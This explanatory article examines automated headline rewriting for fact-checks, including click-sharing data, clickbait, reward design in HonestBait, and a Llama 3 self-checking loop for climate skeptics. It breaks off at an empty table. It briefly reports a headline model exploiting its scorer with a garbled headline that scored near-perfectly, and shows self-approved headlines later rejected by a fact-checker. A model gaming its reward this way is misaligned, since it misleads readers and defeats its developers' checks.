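# Rewriting headlines automatically to spread accurate news: benefits, dangers and safeguards

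## Headlines, corrections and what a rewriting system does

Headline rewriting means replacing a published headline with a new one. Editors have long done it by hand. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built systems in which a language model (a program that produces text one word at a time) writes the new headline from the text of the article. One use is to give corrections of false stories more appealing headlines, in the hope of widening their reach (the number of people who see or read them). The worry is that a system built to attract readers will exaggerate, or that somebody will use it to spread lies.

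A case from the 2016 US election shows the problem. A satirical website, WTOE 5 News, ran a made-up story under the headline "Pope Francis Shocks World, Endorses Donald Trump for President, Releases Statement". FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, responded that October with an article titled *Did the Pope Endorse Trump?* Sanders (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, recalls that the false story drew more engagement on Facebook than any other election story, real or fake, in the last three months of the campaign. Engagement can mean clicks, votes, bookmarks, shares or a stated wish to read, and these do not always rise and fall together. BuzzFeed News, whose count Sanders cites, added up shares, reactions and comments.

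The correction is duller because the fact-checker had to report that nothing had happened, which left little to put in a headline, while the satirist was free to invent the most startling event possible. *HonestBait* (Chen, Wu and Ku, 2023) uses the term "verified news" for articles written to correct a specific false story, and attributes their bland headlines to that corrective purpose.

A fact-checker can also put the answer in the headline. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) states in its headline that Dolly Parton's family "Did NOT Deny" a request from Taylor Swift to headline a tribute concert, and that the story is satire. Someone scrolling past learns the truth from the headline and has little reason to open the article. The FactCheck.org headline gives people some reason to click, but those who don't click learn only that somebody raised the question. Much of the dispute over rewriting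 is about whether a headline should serve people who scroll past or people who click.

### Readers who click and readers who do not

On Facebook, most shares of a link come from people who have not clicked it. S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, and five colleagues reported this in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2024. They used a dataset that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had opened to academics. Facebook says it contains privacy-protected totals for each link, including the ratio of shares without clicks. The team studied more than 35 million links that US users had shared over 100 times between 2017 and 2020. They labeled 8,000 links by hand as political or non-political, then trained a classifier on those and used it to label the rest. The dataset also divided users into five groups, from very liberal to very conservative, based on the pages they followed. The team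 scored each link's political slant by which groups shared it.

About 75% of the shares came from users who hadn't clicked the link, according to Penn State. The total over the four years was about 80 billion, according to *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, published by NJIT, the second author's university. Sharing without clicking was more common for political links from either end of the spectrum than for neutral ones, and more common the closer a link's slant was to the user's own. Meta's fact-checking partners had rated 2,969 of the links false, and users shared those more than 41 million times without opening them.

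The 75% figure needs careful reading because the data are totals, so nobody could follow one person from headline to share, and Meta had added random noise to protect privacy. The team found that the noise mattered less for links with more than 2,395 shares, and analyzed those for the large patterns. Some sharers may have already known the article. Dolan (2024), in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, gives the example of a person who shares a familiar piece without revisiting it. The figure also covers only people who shared links on one platform up to 2020. The proportion of all viewers who never click is probably higher, since most people who see a link neither open it nor share it. Even so, a very large number of people see only the headline, the picture and a line or two of blurb.

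Reading the article does not fully undo a bad headline. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, gave students invented news stories, including one about a town where burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen over the long term. Half the students saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" and half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up". Both fit the facts. In a quiz afterwards, students with the first kind of headline scored 58% on average and those with the second kind 46%, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*. Ecker and his colleagues think the headline steers readers toward one interpretation, which they then struggle to revise. The experiment had only 51 undergraduates, and the effect on memory disappeared when the team used opinion pieces instead. Still, it fits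 the complaint of Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Our Browser Extension Lets Readers Change the Headlines on News Articles*, that a manipulative headline does harm even when the article is accurate, because it tricks some people into clicking and misinforms those who don't.

### Forward reference and the curiosity gap

The usual account of why people click starts from curiosity. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a kind of deprivation that sets in when a person notices a gap in what they know. Writers on headlines call this the curiosity gap. *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge* (Golman and Loewenstein, 2014) later defined an information gap more exactly, as a question that a person is aware of but cannot answer. For example, a professor has an information gap when she knows that her teaching ratings have arrived but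 has not yet looked at them.

By this definition, a headline can fail to open a gap in two ways. It can answer the question it raises, as the Dolly Parton headline does, or it can raise no question at all, as with "Committee Publishes Annual Report". Loewenstein also observed that curiosity is intense, passes quickly and tends to disappoint once satisfied.

The standard way to open a gap on purpose is forward reference, wording that points to information the reader gets only by opening the article. Blom and Hansen (2015), in *Click bait*, analyzed 100,000 headlines from ten Danish news sites and distinguished two forms. Discourse deixis points ahead to a part of the text itself, as in the example that opens their abstract, "This is why you should read this article." Cataphora uses a word whose meaning the reader can fill in only later. In the invented headline "She Swam the Channel at 71",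 the reader has to click to find out who "she" is.

A headline can use forward reference without saying anything false. FactCheck.org could have called its article "This Is What the Pope Actually Said About Elections", since the article does include his answer to reporters that he never comments on electoral campaigns. That headline would probably have made a few more people curious, but those who scrolled past would not have learned from it that the endorsement was invented.

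Clickbait headlines win clicks by withholding or exaggerating what the article says. Blom and Hansen found that forward-referring headlines serve mainly as clickbait, and they link the technique's frequent use to commercial pressure and tabloid style. A system that adds forward references to corrections therefore uses the part of clickbait that attracts readers and is meant to avoid the rest. People disagree about how much a headline can withhold before it becomes clickbait.

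### False, unfaithful and misleading headlines

Suppose a newspaper in the invented town of Eastbrook wants to correct a rumor that the tap water is poisonous. The reporter writes that inspectors tested 400 homes in March and found lead above the legal limit in three of them. The inspectors traced the lead to old pipes inside those three houses and found the town's supply clean. The article's only error is the month, which should be May. Three possible headlines for it each go wrong in a different way.

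| Headline | Is it true? | Does the article support it? | What someone who reads no further will think |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eastbrook Water Supply Came Up Clean in March Tests" | No, the tests took place in May | Yes | The water is fine, and the tests were in March |
| "Eastbrook Will Replace Its Old Pipes This Year" | Unknown | No, the article contains nothing about replacement | The town has a plan for its pipes |
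| "Inspectors Find Lead Above Legal Limit in Eastbrook Tap Water" | Yes | Yes | The town's water is unsafe |

The headline about the March tests is false but faithful. A headline is faithful if it agrees with its article, so a faithful headline repeats the reporter's mistakes. The headline about replacing pipes is unfaithful, and would remain so even if the town council announced such a plan the next morning. The headline about lead is misleading because it leaves a false impression even though every word in it is true. This is especially bad for a correction, because the headline revives the rumor the reporter meant to refute.

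Misleading headlines can reach very large audiences. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, a well-regarded news outlet ran a headline suggesting that the vaccine had killed a doctor, who died two weeks after receiving it. Further down, the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. The link got 54.9 million views on Facebook, more than six times the combined views of all vaccine content that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

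In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) test whether a news preview, meaning the headline and picture, is misleading by comparing what a reader would conclude from it alone with what the same reader would conclude from the full article. The preview is misleading if the two conclusions differ substantially about what kind of event it was or what follows from it. In one of their examples, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on people breaking the law, while the article is largely about public worry that the operations were hitting ordinary immigrants.

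Readers can still disagree when they apply this test. *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models* (Rony, Haque and colleagues, 2024) counts "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer" as misleading because the article ties the risk to any very hot drink, and a reader might switch to scalding coffee. Others might call that headline narrow but not misleading. Three annotators judged 60 headlines for the same study and disagreed on 19.

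### How a model writes a headline and how a classifier checks it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. To write a headline, it processes the article, picks a first word, adds that word to the text, computes new probabilities, and repeats this until it picks a marker that means "stop". Its tendencies come from training. Developers can train it on many articles paired with their published headlines, so that it writes roughly as those headline writers did, or they can give a general-purpose model a written instruction.

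Neither method guarantees an attractive headline. To push the model toward some chosen quality, developers can use a reward, which is a number that training teaches the model to increase. A scorer, often a second model, takes a finished headline and returns, say, 0.9 for a gripping one and 0.2 for a dull one. Reinforcement learning is the procedure that turns those numbers into changes in the model. In a common form, the model writes a headline, the scorer returns a reward $R$, and the procedure compares it with a baseline $b$, the reward that the model can currently expect. It then adjusts the model so as to lower

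$$L = -(R - b)\,\log P(\text{headline} \mid \text{article}),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the headline it wrote. If $R$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.6, the difference is positive, and the way to lower $L$ is to raise $P$: the model becomes more likely to write that sort of headline again. If $R$ is 0.2, the difference is negative and the probability goes down. After many thousands of rounds the model has drifted toward whatever earns a high score, whether or not the score tracks what the developers wanted.

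An attractiveness score does not measure accuracy, so developers often add a score for faithfulness to the article. A common tool for this is a textual entailment classifier. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. The classifier learns from correctly labelled pairs of texts. Given an article and a headline, it produces a probability for each of a few labels, typically "entailment" and "contradiction", often with a third for headlines that the article neither supports nor rules out. A system that scores its own headlines against the article, during training or after writing, performs self-verification. Developers can include the score in the reward alongside the one for attractiveness, or use it to decide whether to discard a finished headline.

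Even a flawless entailment classifier would catch only one of the three Eastbrook headlines, the one about replacing pipes. It would pass the one about the March tests because the article has the same wrong month, and the one about lead because, if the article is true, inspectors did find lead in Eastbrook tap water. It would miss these two because entailment doesn't measure whether the article is true or what impression the headline leaves on a reader.

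### Four positions

Supporters of rewriting headlines to compete with false news argue that accurate articles lose readers partly because their headlines are dull, and that a model with a faithfulness check can win some of those readers back. Critics of training models for attention reply that a model rewarded for attracting readers will end up sacrificing accuracy to do so. Another objection is that the method is dual-use, meaning that it serves harmful ends as readily as the intended ones, since anyone who can make a correction more attractive can do the same for a lie. Defenders of editorial control think that choosing a headline is a judgment that editors should continue to make and be accountable for.

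## The case for making corrections as attractive as false news

Fact-checkers can compete with false stories by writing better headlines, even though they can't invent more startling events. Supporters of rewriting think fact-checkers should learn how from fake news itself, which Chen and colleagues describe as a way to "fight fire with fire". Their system, HonestBait, learns the writing techniques common in fake headlines, above all forward reference, and uses them in new headlines for verified news. They deny that it imitates fake news, since the headlines it learns to reproduce are all verified. A faithfulness check during training is meant to keep out exaggeration.

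A few years before the system, Bhowmik, Rony and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Examining the Role of Clickbait Headlines to Engage Readers* that reliable health articles be given clickbait headlines, written first by hand and later by machine. They argued that clickbait is questionable only when the article doesn't deliver what the headline promises. They also recognized that the main difficulty is to avoid misleading the many people who never open the article. The paper was a research plan and reported no results. It deliberately excluded vaccination because many participants would already have made up their minds. That is sensible in an experiment, but many corrections have to reach people with firmly held opinions.

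### Which headlines readers preferred

Chen and colleagues first tested whether readers find fake headlines more appealing, using preferences on 8,424 Chinese headlines and 6,497 English ones. Readers preferred fake headlines to verified ones by 39.75% to 23.60% in Chinese and by 34.57% to 30.33% in English. The English margin is about a quarter of the Chinese one, so the Chinese data give much better support to the premise that corrections lose readers because of their headlines.

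The difference in forward reference was far larger. Among the Chinese headlines that readers preferred, 73.48% contained a forward reference, compared with 22.35% of those they rejected. In English, the figures were 85.32% and 17.72%.

The study can't show that adding a forward reference to a dull headline makes people like it, because nobody added or removed forward references while keeping everything else the same. One pair from the Chinese data has the fake headline "Testing cancer using only one drop of blood! This is amazing." and the verified headline "The truth of using one drop of blood to test cancer." A reader who picks the fake one may be responding to the promise of a medical breakthrough. If people who invent breakthroughs also like to use forward references, preferred headlines will contain many of them even if readers don't care about them. (The verified headline arguably contains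 one too, since the reader has to open the article to find out what the truth is.) Chen and colleagues object that click counts don't separate interest in the writing from interest in the event, and the same objection applies to their own preference data.

Experiments can separate the two, but the Engaging News Project, a US research project, got discouraging results when it tested forward-reference headlines. They led to no different reactions, expectations or anticipated engagement than traditional headlines, and question headlines did worse than traditional ones. According to *Readers perceive question-based headlines more negatively, study shows*, an article on the trade site journalism.co.uk, the team showed the headlines to 2,057 US adults under the names of outlets such as USA Today and Fox News. However, the headlines were about policy issues such as immigration, and the team measured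 only what people said they would do. Someone who feels no more curious about a vague headline on immigration might still click on a vague one about a miracle cure.

Data on real clicks are more favorable to the idea. *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment* (Kuiken, Schuth and colleagues, 2017) studied Blendle, a Dutch service that sells single newspaper articles. Blendle's editors rewrote the original headlines for a daily newsletter, often adding a "why" or a "what" that turned a statement into a forward reference. "How predictable is the weather?" became "Why is the weather forecast so often wrong?" Click rates had risen drastically when Blendle began rewriting. The study compared 1,828 original headlines with the rewritten ones, then tested which features were associated with more clicks, after accounting for a headline's position in the newsletter. Most of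 the features associated with clickbait were. But models trained to predict a headline's success from those features alone did not do significantly better than a simple baseline, so features that help on average may be of little use for predicting whether a particular headline will work. As in the preference study, the headlines with a given feature and those without it belonged to different articles, which weakens the comparison.

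### Earlier rewards for attracting readers

HonestBait combines two lines of research, one on making generated headlines more attractive and one on making them more faithful.

In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) built what they believed was the first system to write sensational headlines by reinforcement learning. They needed a scorer to provide the reward, but had no headlines labelled as sensational to train it on. Instead, they used headlines that had drawn many comments on Tencent News, a large Chinese news site, as sensational examples. They used headlines written by a summarizing model as unsensational examples, reasoning that a summary loses whatever made the original exciting. The scorer was right on 65% of 100 headlines that people had labelled, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

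A model trained against such a weak scorer soon learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. One version produced a headline that translates as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", and the scorer gave it 0.99996 out of 1. Xu and colleagues responded by also training the model to imitate published headlines. Imitation counted for more when the published headline was already sensational, and the reward counted for more when it was dull. Ten annotators then judged whether headlines for 50 articles were sensational. They said yes for 60.8% of the system's headlines, 42.6% of those from the same model trained without the reward, and 57.8% of the published ones.

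The annotators also rated the headlines' fluency, but nobody asked them about faithfulness. Some of the system's changes were harmless, such as adding "In Serious Trouble!" to the start of a headline about black spots in a Nikon camera's photographs. Others changed the story. The model without the reward wrote "View: the trap of economic recovery in India", while the sensational version was "Will India become the next China?" The researchers acknowledge at the end that such work raises ethical questions.

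In *Attractive or Faithful?*, Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020) tried to keep attractive headlines faithful to the article. Their system selects a sentence from the article and rewrites it as a headline. Its reward is the sum of two scores. One measures word overlap with the published headline, as a proxy for faithfulness. The other comes from a popularity predictor trained on comment counts from the Daily Mail's website to predict whether a headline drew more comments than the median. The predictor was right 65.46% of the time, hardly better than the earlier scorer.

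In a survey of 73 people, participants chose the system's headline as the one they would click in 63.1% of comparisons with an earlier system that had no popularity reward. The abstract gives a higher figure, 71.03%, which appears to be the relative gain, since 63.1 is about 71% more than 36.9. Participants found the two systems' headlines about equally relevant to a summary of the article, which is encouraging, but a relevant headline can still get a fact wrong. The survey did not compare the system with human headline writers. In an automatic comparison, the predictor classed 44.06% of the system's headlines as attractive, compared with 24.53% of the published ones. However, the system was trained to score well on that kind of predictor, so the result mainly shows that the training worked.

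Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, suspected that models learn to invent facts because of flaws in their training data. To save computing time, researchers had commonly trained headline models on only the first sentence or first few sentences of each article. People had written the published headlines with access to the whole article, so the headlines often contain facts missing from those opening sentences. A model trained on such pairs learns to add facts that aren't in its input. Given a sentence about militants who killed five men in a village, one model wrote "Suspected Militants Kill Five in Kashmir", although the sentence didn't say where the village was.

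Matsumaru and colleagues asked people to check 1,000 pairs of text and headline in each of two collections, one English and one Japanese. The text used for training entailed the headline in 70.3% of the English pairs and 61.4% of the Japanese ones. When people checked against the full articles, the figures rose to 92.8% and 94.2%, so even professional headlines sometimes go beyond their articles. The team trained an entailment classifier for each language, removed the pairs that failed, and filled the gaps with model-written headlines for the discarded articles. One judge then read 109 headlines per language from the old and new models. The share of truthful headlines rose from 77.06% to 85.32% in English and from 89.91% to 92.66% in Japanese. The method seems sound in principle, but the evidence is modest, since these gains amount to nine more truthful headlines in English and three more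 in Japanese.

Filtering cleans the examples before training starts. The reward can also include the entailment classifier's score, as Pasunuru and Bansal did for summaries in 2018. HonestBait does this and also rewards forward reference.

### How HonestBait learns to write

The training data is PANCO, a collection of 7,930 pairs, each with a fake story and a verified article about the same event. Each pair includes the headlines and text of both, with labels for the types of forward reference in the headlines. Five annotators added the labels after scoring above 80% on a test of forward reference.

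The pairs come from a fake-news contest held in 2019 with WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Contestants were given the headlines of a known fake story and a second article, and had to decide whether the second headline agreed with the first, disagreed with it or was unrelated. *Fake News Detection as Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Niven and Kao, 2019), which describes the third-placed entry, translates one of the pairs that disagree. The fake headline is "Over 1,000 foreigners dissect children and steal their organs", and the other is "The rumour of 1,000 foreigners harvesting children's organs strikes again". Yang, Niven and Kao also noticed that many headlines appeared in both the training data and the test data, which let them work out the labels of 6,888 test pairs by logic. If A disagrees with B, and B agrees with C, then A disagrees with C. If repeats like these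 survived into PANCO, HonestBait may have been trained on some of its test stories, which would make it look better than it is.

HonestBait writes headlines with a pointer network, a fairly small model even by the standards of 2023. At each step, the network either picks a word from its vocabulary or copies one from the article, and it learns when to do each. Copying helps with names, which are often too rare to be in the vocabulary.

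Two further models are a predictor, which identifies the types of forward reference in a headline, and a proposer, which suggests types that would suit a given article. The writer earns a forward-reference reward, $R_{\text{fr}}$, for using the suggested techniques. This reward is the main difference from the earlier systems. An exciting event draws many comments even if the headline is flat, whereas a score for forward reference depends on how the headline is written.

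The faithfulness scorer is an entailment classifier trained on verified headlines paired with their own articles, as positive examples, and on pairs in which the headline doesn't follow from the article. Many verified headlines contain the word "rumor" or "verification", so the classifier learned to rate headlines with those words as faithful, regardless of what else they said. It also too often gave that rating to headlines that shared many words with the article. Chen and colleagues fixed this by training a second, simpler model that used only which words occurred, and so could learn little except shortcuts. They then made the main classifier rely on information that the simpler model didn't use. The scorer's accuracy is 0.83, so it misclassifies about one pair in six.

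A sensationalism scorer, of the general kind that Xu and colleagues had introduced, provides the last part of the reward. The full reward for a headline is

$$R = R_{\text{fr}} + \alpha R_{\text{faith}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{sen}},$$

where $R_{\text{faith}}$ is the faithfulness score, $R_{\text{sen}}$ is the sensationalism score and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.4$ because it worked best on their validation data. Faithfulness therefore has a weight of 0.4 and sensationalism a weight of 0.6.

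### A reward that a less faithful headline can win

Suppose the system drafts two headlines for the article about Eastbrook's water, with forward references that earn the same $R_{\text{fr}}$. One is "Is Eastbrook's Water Poisoned? Here Is Where Inspectors Found Lead". The other is "Eastbrook's Poisoned Water: Here Is What Inspectors Found in the Pipes". Say the scorers give the first draft 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for sensationalism, and the second 0.5 and 0.9. (These scores are invented.) Leaving out $R_{\text{fr}}$, the first draft earns

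$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.60$$

and the second earns

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74.$$

The less faithful headline gets the higher reward. If the model's expected reward on the same scale is 0.67, training makes the second headline more likely and the first less likely, even though both scorers worked perfectly. The first headline would score higher here only if $\alpha$ were above about 0.56. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a gain of 0.2 in sensationalism offsets a loss of 0.3 in faithfulness. An even smaller gain in forward reference would offset the same loss, because forward reference has a weight of 1.

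The reward is only part of what the model learns from. The quantity that training lowers is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{imitation}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{reward}}.$$

The imitation loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each word of the published verified headline. The reward loss is the reinforcement-learning loss with $R$ as the reward. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the imitation loss gets a fifth of the weight. It mainly keeps the output readable, because a model trained on the reward alone often produces broken sentences. It also teaches the model to write more like fact-checkers, whose headlines are usually faithful.

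Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of $\alpha$ with sample headlines for a story about formaldehyde in clothing. With no weight on faithfulness, the system wrote "How much harm will new clothes do to our body?!", which they compare to fake news. With all of the adjustable weight on faithfulness, it wrote "Formaldehyde is a carcinogen." At the chosen setting of 0.4, it wrote "Rumor has it that formaldehyde in new clothes causes cancer." They consider this setting a success because its headlines stay accurate and become more attractive. In English, at least, this headline is a strange way to correct a rumor, because "rumor has it" repeats the claim without rejecting it. The Chinese original may make it clearer that the rumor is false.

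Chen and colleagues call the faithfulness score a self-verification process, but the system uses it only during training, as part of the reward that shapes what the model tends to write. After training, the system doesn't check the headlines the model writes. A filter that discarded every finished headline scoring below, say, 0.8 would stop the second Eastbrook draft however exciting it was. Some bad headlines would still get through because the scorer makes mistakes, but sensationalism could no longer make up for a low faithfulness score.

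### How the headlines did with judges

To evaluate HonestBait, Chen and colleagues took 100 articles from PANCO's test data and asked five native speakers to compare headlines in pairs. The judges could read the article but didn't know which system had written each headline. They chose which headline made them want to read further, which was more faithful to the article and which was more fluent, or called a tie. The published results give the difference between the two systems' shares of wins. If judges preferred HonestBait's headline in 42% of comparisons and the rival's in 12.5%, HonestBait's lead was 29.5 points.

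The table gives HonestBait's lead over several rivals, so a negative number means the rival did better. ProphetNet is a general text-writing model that learned to predict several words ahead and had no reward for attractiveness. The last three rows show versions of HonestBait with one part of the reward removed.

| HonestBait compared with | Makes the judge want to read on | Faithfulness | Fluency |
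|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written verified headlines | +11.25 | −1.00 | −8.34 |
| The 2019 sensationalism system | +6.00 | +22.33 | +9.25 |
| ProphetNet | +5.60 | +5.50 | −4.33 |
| HonestBait without the faithfulness scorer | +4.00 | +11.50 | +6.75 |
| HonestBait without the sensationalism scorer | +19.50 | +4.00 | +9.75 |
| HonestBait without the forward-reference reward | +16.00 | +5.50 | +6.25 |

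The most important result is HonestBait's lead of 11.25 percentage points over human-written headlines. The paper's abstract gives it as "+11.25%", which could be misread as 11% more clicks. The study measured engagement by judges' stated wish to read, not by clicks, and 11.25 is the difference between two shares of votes. The lead would be the same if judges had preferred HonestBait in 40% of comparisons and the human headline in 28.75%, or if those figures had been 15% and 3.75%, with ties in the remaining comparisons.

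The lead is also less precise than two decimal places imply. Suppose that each judge voted on each article, making 500 votes, and that 30% were ties. If the votes were all independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 7 points either way. But five people looking at the same two headlines will tend to agree. If they always agreed, the 500 votes would give only as much information as 100, and the margin would be about 16 points. The real margin is somewhere between the two, so HonestBait probably did beat the human headlines, but perhaps by much less than 11 points. The one point it lost on faithfulness is well within the margin of error, so there may have been no real loss, or a loss of several points, which would matter a good deal for corrections.

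Chen and colleagues also recruited their annotators from their own lab, so the judges worked on language technology and knew some linguistics. Sensibly, the people who judged the headlines were not the ones who had labelled the forward references. Still, five specialists who have just received the article can't show how a headline fares with people who are scrolling past it among many other things.

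The versions with parts removed are better evidence for the method than the preference study, because they generated headlines for the same articles. Removing the forward-reference reward lowered attractiveness by 16 points, even with the sensationalism scorer still in place, so something about rewarding forward reference did make the headlines more appealing, at least to these judges. Removing the faithfulness scorer lowered faithfulness by 11.5 points, so the check has an effect even though sensationalism has more weight in the formula. It also lowered attractiveness by 4 points. That small difference may be noise, but supporters can fairly point out that there's no sign here that the check made headlines duller. The two aims conflict in the Eastbrook example, but they may conflict less often on real articles.

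HonestBait scored 11.25 points higher than the human headlines on attractiveness, but only 5.6 points higher than ProphetNet, a model with no reward for attracting readers. These margins don't simply add and subtract, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a more capable writer could deliver a fair part of the benefit without any special reward.

### The blood-test headline

Chen and colleagues show what their system can do by printing several systems' headlines for one verified article, along with a translated excerpt. The article is about Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, whom it calls "the woman version of Jobs". She became famous by proposing to test for cancer with a single drop of blood, and then her lies came out. The article then cites an expert on liquid biopsies, which look for signs of a tumor in blood or another body fluid. The expert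 says these tests aren't yet the gold standard in clinics and can't completely replace tissue biopsies, in which doctors remove a piece of the suspected tumor.

HonestBait's headline was "A drop of blood can detect cancer? Experts clarified: it's a scam!" It is livelier than the human one, "The truth of using one drop of blood to test cancer", and it answers the question it raises. A person who scrolls past learns that the claim is false, which the human headline doesn't tell them. Chen and colleagues fault two rival systems for asking whether a drop of blood can detect cancer, or how to prevent it, without answering. They present HonestBait's headline as the one that attracts readers, clarifies the false claim and matches the content.

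The headline matches the article text printed in the paper only loosely. That text includes one expert, not several, and that expert doesn't call anything a scam. Saying that liquid biopsies can't *completely* replace tissue biopsies grants that they have some use. The dishonesty the article reports is Holmes's. The headline combines her fraud with the expert's authority to make a claim that appears nowhere in the printed text. The original article is longer, so other experts may have been harsher elsewhere in it.

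HonestBait's headline could also do some harm. Someone who reads only the headline may conclude that doctors regard blood tests for cancer as fraudulent, and might remember that if an oncologist later suggests one. ProphetNet's headline for the same article, "Clarification: Blood test cannot determine cancer", is also too sweeping, but it's closer to what the expert said and contains no accusation. The simplest system in the comparison, a pointer network without any of HonestBait's rewards, copied a name from the article and produced "Rumors! Jobs, really tells you the truth!" HonestBait's headline is much better than that, which may be why its overstatement is easy to miss. A copy editor could quickly have changed it to "Can a Drop of Blood Detect Cancer? Elizabeth Holmes Lied About It", which keeps the question and the scandal but leaves out the expert.

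Chen and colleagues report that HonestBait still occasionally produces false information, and they describe it as academic work that is "not ready for production". They intend it as an aid for journalists, who would treat its headlines as suggestions, and they warn that malicious people could use it for fake news. The system works only in Chinese, and adapting it to another language would mean labelling forward references again, which is slow and needs trained annotators.

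Later systems pursue the same two aims with different methods. Yang, Lian and Ao (2025), in *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*, adapt headlines to each reader's interests and add a training step to keep them consistent with the facts. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses two guides to steer a large language model, one toward engagement and the other away from clickbait, and the balance between them can be adjusted while the model is writing.

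## Rewriting headlines by prompting and steering large language models

A general-purpose language model can write headlines from an instruction alone, whereas HonestBait's developers first had to label thousands of examples and train several scoring models. In an early example, *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, an article and asked for three headlines that were "attractive, clear, accurate and inoffensive", without showing it any sample headlines. Chen and colleagues had used a weight to balance attractiveness against accuracy, but this prompt asks for both and leaves the balance to the model.

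General models also interpret articles more accurately than the systems they replaced. In *Importance-Aware Learning for Neural Headline Editing* (2019), an expert checked 100 headlines from a system trained for the task and found nearly 53% of them inappropriate to the article. About three quarters of those had errors of comprehension or logic. Many of the mistakes came from nicknames, such as "Melon", which is what Chinese fans call the basketball player Carmelo Anthony. A general model's training data covers a large part of the web and probably includes the nickname. Once models could reliably follow an article, researchers began to give them subtler tasks, such as writing a headline for people who would rather avoid the subject.

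### Headlines for climate skeptics

HonestBait tries to make headlines more tempting, while Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) tried to make them less off-putting in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics’ engagement with climate science*. They draw on research on information avoidance, the tendency to avoid facts that threaten one's feelings, beliefs or way of life. Telling skeptics about the scientific consensus reduces their skepticism in experiments, but experimenters can make people read what they would scroll past at home.

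The team collected 58 climate articles from mainstream outlets, all published since 2022 and all containing scientific data, references to studies or statements by scientists. They rewrote the headlines with Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta that is now far behind the best. They chose it because anyone can download the same version and repeat the work. For each article, they ran this loop:

1. Llama 3 receives the article and writes five headlines. They must be true to the article and must not conflict with the beliefs of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. They don't have to support those beliefs, and the prompt allows a neutral stance.
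2. Llama 3 receives the five headlines along with the published one, and picks the one that conflicts least with those beliefs.
3. Llama 3 receives its choice together with the article, and answers "Misleading" or "Not Misleading".
4. If it picked the published headline, or answered "Misleading", the loop starts again.

In the third step, the model checks the headline it has written, which HonestBait doesn't do. But the same model writes, selects and judges the headlines, and the loop continues until one passes. Bago and his colleagues included the two self-evaluation steps because such steps sometimes improve a model's output, but they say they can't be sure this is true for headlines.

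In the working paper by Bago and colleagues, the loop changed "Inside the Giant 'Sky Rivers' Swelling with Climate Change" to "Chasing the Storm: Scientists Fly into Atmospheric Rivers to Improve Forecasts". It turned "The Foods that Reverse Climate Change" into a question about whether precision agriculture and gene editing are the future of food production. The word "climate" appears in four of the five original headlines and in none of the rewritten ones. At least in these examples, much of the method consists of leaving out the subject that skeptics avoid. The loop also changed "Climate Science is Sound. Satellite Timelapse Doesn't Disprove Sea Level Rise" to "Experts Say Satellite Images Alone Can't Detect Sea Level Rise", which a skeptic could take as a point against the science.

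### From 58 headlines to 28

All 58 rewritten headlines had passed Llama 3's own check. The team then put them through two tests with people.

In the first, 302 Americans who answered "no" or "don't know" when asked if they believed in climate change rated headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. They imagined having to read each article and rated how much they expected to agree with it, regret reading it, feel good, and feel bad. Rewriting had the intended effect on all four ratings, with the largest effect on expected agreement. The team dropped 11 headlines for which the average effect was the opposite of what they intended.

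This test also compared headlines written for people who deny that the climate is changing with headlines written for people who accept that it is changing but don't think humans are the cause. The first set did better, so the team used only that one.

A professional fact-checker then read the remaining 47 articles with their new headlines. A headline passed if it contained no untrue information, represented the article accurately, and scored at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy. The fact-checker rejected 19 headlines (40%), all of which Llama 3 had approved and skeptics had responded to. The standard was deliberately strict, so a rejected headline wasn't necessarily false.

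That left 28 headlines. A separate copy of Llama 3 compared them with the originals for signs of clickbait such as negativity and sensationalism. It found no increase and some evidence of a decrease, which is plausible for headlines designed to sound neutral. Bago and colleagues say the method has only the "potential" for automation, because people had to discard so many headlines. The experiment tested only the half of Llama 3's output that passed human screening, so the results don't apply to a system that publishes whatever the loop produces.

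### What skeptics upvoted and bookmarked

The main experiment had 1,999 US participants, recruited online to match the population by age, sex and party. The team classed 1,414 as believers, who thought global warming was mostly caused by humans, and 469 as skeptics. (The article's text gives 479 skeptics in one place, but its counts add up to 469.) Of the skeptics, 412 blamed natural causes and 57 said no warming was happening, so most were not the kind of person named in Llama 3's prompt.

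Each participant saw an imitation of a social media feed with 20 headlines, 11 about climate and 9 about other science. About half the participants saw the original climate headlines and half the rewritten ones. Participants first had to upvote or downvote every post, then bookmark at least ten articles they would be interested in reading, knowing that they would have to read one.

On simple averages, skeptics upvoted 11 percentage points more and bookmarked 7 points more when the headlines were rewritten. The table's estimates come from a statistical model that allows for differences between headlines and between people. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this large if rewriting had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

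| | Change in upvotes | Change in bookmarks |
|---|---|---|
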